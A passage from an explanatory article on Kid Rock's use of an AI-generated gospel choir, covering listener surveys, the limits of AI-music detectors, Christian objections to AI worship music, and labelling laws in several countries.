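| Spotify credits | Which parts AI generated | Generated vocals |
| Deezer tag | Whether the song is 100% AI-generated | No tag |
| Billboard | Deezer's detector | Probably not identified as AI |
| Grammys | Meaningful human contribution | Eligible |

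The first three results all depend on Kid Rock's label reporting the choir. The two systems that check the audio directly look for a different kind of song.

### Whether listeners can tell

The most quoted figure is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from an online survey that Ipsos, a polling company, ran for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. The 9,000 participants, aged 18 to 65, lived in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil and Japan. They heard three tracks and had to judge whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and 97% failed the test. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

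The figure is less simple than it looks. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, a person tossing a coin for each would pass one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants passed. If they judged each track independently and with equal accuracy p, then:

p³ = 0.03, so p ≈ 0.31

The participants would have been right about each track only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have been consistently fooled, perhaps because the generated tracks sounded more like modern recordings than a song from 1970 did. Or the survey may have allowed "don't know" answers and counted them as failures. With only three tracks, a different selection might have produced a much better or worse score.

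The result is also hard to apply to a background choir. Participants judged whether a whole song was AI-generated. For "Heal My Faith" the correct answer is no, and a listener could give it without noticing anything about the choir. A fully generated song has many possible clues, including the lead singer's diction, the drums and the words, while a backing choir has only its own sound, partly covered by a band and a lead vocal. This suggests that a generated choir is harder to spot, though real musicians playing alongside it might make any oddness in the voices stand out.

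The song can't show whether listeners can tell a generated choir from a human one, because Kid Rock told *Billboard* about the generated choirs before the album went on sale. A better test would use two versions of one song, one with a hired choir and one with a generated choir, both singing the same notes and words at the same volume. Each participant would hear one version and say whether people were singing the backing vocals. If participants answered "yes" equally often for both versions, they couldn't tell the difference. Repeating the test with several songs, and with some participants who sing in gospel choirs, would show whether experience helps.

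The survey's questions about what people want also covered only songs that are 100% AI-generated, so the results don't show how many people want a label on "Heal My Faith". For fully AI-generated music, 80% agreed that it should be clearly labeled, and 52% wanted it kept out of the main charts. Among streaming users, 45% would like to filter it out and 40% would skip it. Deezer commissioned the survey and promotes its own detector, so it benefits from these answers, though 80% is too large a majority to dismiss for that reason.

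### Whether software can tell

Detection software looks for traces that people can't hear. One kind comes from the music generator's decoder, which repeats the same operations many times and can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. These peaks run through the whole of a fully generated song, but when only the choir is generated, the band and lead singer may mask them, and the choir may be silent for most of the track.

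Ordinary production could weaken the traces further. Changing the choir's pitch moves the peaks, and reverberation and equalisation alter them. A detector might do better if software first extracted the backing vocals, but such software often uses neural networks too and could leave its own traces.

Deezer describes its detector only for fully generated music, so its results don't show whether it would detect this choir. Making a detector sensitive enough to catch a few bars of generated singing would also risk more false alarms. Saving Country Music reported that by July 2026 Deezer was receiving about 91,000 generated songs a day, just over half of all uploads. If a more sensitive detector were wrong about only 1% of the nearly 90,000 other uploads, it would wrongly flag almost 900 recordings a day. For partly generated songs, a truthful credit from the producer is likely to remain a better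 source than a detector.

### Whether software can sing gospel

Some Christians would object to a generated choir even if every listener knew about it, because they see gospel singing as an act of faith. On this view, choir members are praising God when they sing a line of praise and giving testimony when they sing about being saved, and the singing matters because they mean it. A music generator can produce the sound, but nobody has praised God or testified to anything, so making the singing sound better wouldn't resolve the objection.

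This became a public dispute in November 2025 over Solomon Ray, a soul singer whom the rapper Christopher "Topher" Townsend created with AI. Solomon Ray reached number one on Billboard's gospel digital song sales chart and on Apple Music's Christian song lists, and had more than 7 million streams by that December, according to Axios (2025). The sales chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so the streams are better evidence of an audience.

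Forrest Frank, a popular Christian singer, objected in a video that AI does not have the Holy Spirit, and found it strange that people would open their spirit to something without one. Townsend replied that the music was an extension of his creativity, and that a Christian had inspired it even if no Christian had performed it. Axios adds that Solomon Ray raised questions about race, since he is an invented Black artist in a tradition that Black churches did much to create. It is unclear how far these questions apply to Kid Rock's choir. Musicology Now's *"We Are Charlie Kirk" and the Gospel According to AI* notes that "gospel" covers varied styles from both Black and white communities, and the Southern Gospel singers he asked for usually belong to a mostly white tradition.

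In *Listening to AI Worship Music Makes Me Jealous*, Saint-Ulysse (2026) makes the related argument that God created people with limits for a reason. This bears directly on Kid Rock's defence of the AI choir, that he had too little time. Assembling a choir takes patience and means depending on other people, and a Christian might think both are good for someone making a gospel record.

The usual reply is that worship music already relies on machines. An organ is a machine, many churches sing along to backing tracks, and a recording of a devout choir isn't praying when someone plays it in a car. On this view, all that matters is whether the listener is moved to pray. Psalm 148 gives this reply some support, since it calls on the sun, the moon and the sea to praise God, and none of them can mean it the way a singer does.

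Frank's side can answer the point about recordings by saying that a recorded choir preserves something people did, much as a letter preserves what its writer meant, while a generated choir has no such event behind it. Hired singers are a problem for this answer, because a producer who books a dozen session singers doesn't ask what they believe, and some will be singing for the fee. Requiring the performers to have faith would therefore rule out many admired gospel records as well as Kid Rock's, while requiring only that they be human would mean the objection is no longer really about faith.

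Christians had a similar argument in the fourth century, when the Donatists, a movement in North Africa, held that a sacrament was invalid if an unworthy priest performed it. Augustine replied that a sacrament's validity came from God and did not depend on the priest's character. A defender of session singers could use his argument, and so could Townsend, although Augustine assumed that a priest would perform the sacrament.

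Some Christians already make music with AI. Christian Today's *Nashville team uses AI to convert whole Bible into musical form* covers a project that would have been very expensive with human singers, since the Protestant Bible has 1,189 chapters. In Evangelicals Now's *Music-making* (2026), David Shepherd describes making music with AI and acknowledges that just admitting this would concern some Christians, who associate worship songs with gifted musicians seeking to glorify God.

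These writers are discussing AI and Christian music in general. Christian reviewers who object to the choir on this album are hard to find. The Christian Post's *Kid Rock’s ‘Halfway 2 Jesus’ preaches a New American Jesus* (2026) is highly critical of the album, but for its theology. It also notes that Kid Rock calls this a Christian album while saying that he "didn't get saved", so anyone who requires faith from the choir would presumably ask about his faith too.

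The objection to an AI choir is much stronger for a church service than for a commercial album. A congregation gathers to worship together, and replacing its choir with software would take away part of what people came to do. Someone who buys *Halfway 2 Jesus* may want worship, entertainment or a verse by Eminem. Disclosure matters most to listeners who want worship, because they might pray along with the choir and feel deceived when they later learn it was AI-generated.

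### Regulation "at the highest levels"

Kid Rock told Maher he was "one thousand percent" sure that AI needs to be "regulated at the highest levels", but Galiher doesn't quote him proposing a specific rule. A year earlier, he had suggested legislation in remarks to Core Memory that would protect people who make music but wouldn't necessarily give listeners any information. Rock Celebrities' *Kid Rock Dares AI Songwriters to Use His Voice, Even the Trolls* also covers those remarks.

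No federal law in the United States requires a label on AI-generated music. The proposals that get the most attention in the music business concern copyright and copied voices. *AI Could Endanger the Music Industry*, from Senator Blackburn's office, argues for action on copied voices with examples such as a fake recording of Celine Dion singing the gospel song "Heal Me Lord", which Dion warned her fans about in March 2025. A law against such fakes wouldn't require anyone to label a generated choir.

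California's AI Transparency Act goes further. Its main requirements were scheduled to begin in August 2026. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio the generators produce, and offer a free tool to detect it. Suno is probably large enough to be covered. But the act doesn't require a musician who uses the output in a song to tell listeners, and mixing the choir with a band might make the mark unreadable.

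The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to marking. It also requires people who publish a deepfake to disclose it, with a lighter duty for artistic works, but it defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A generic choir probably falls outside that definition. The Act also requires companies with general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* explains. It is debatable whether a model that only makes music counts as general-purpose, and even if it does, the summary would describe the software, not the songs people make with it.

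China's rules come closer to informing the listener. Since September 2025, they have required services to put noticeable labels on some AI-generated content. For audio, the label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound. A spoken notice would be excessive for a backing choir and would spoil the song for people who don't mind that the choir is generated.

A law could require record labels to report AI-generated performances to streaming services, and require the services to show them in the credits. Apple's plan to make disclosure mandatory would do much the same on its own service. Either rule would need a penalty for false reports, because a generated choir in an otherwise human recording is the kind of AI use that others are least likely to discover.
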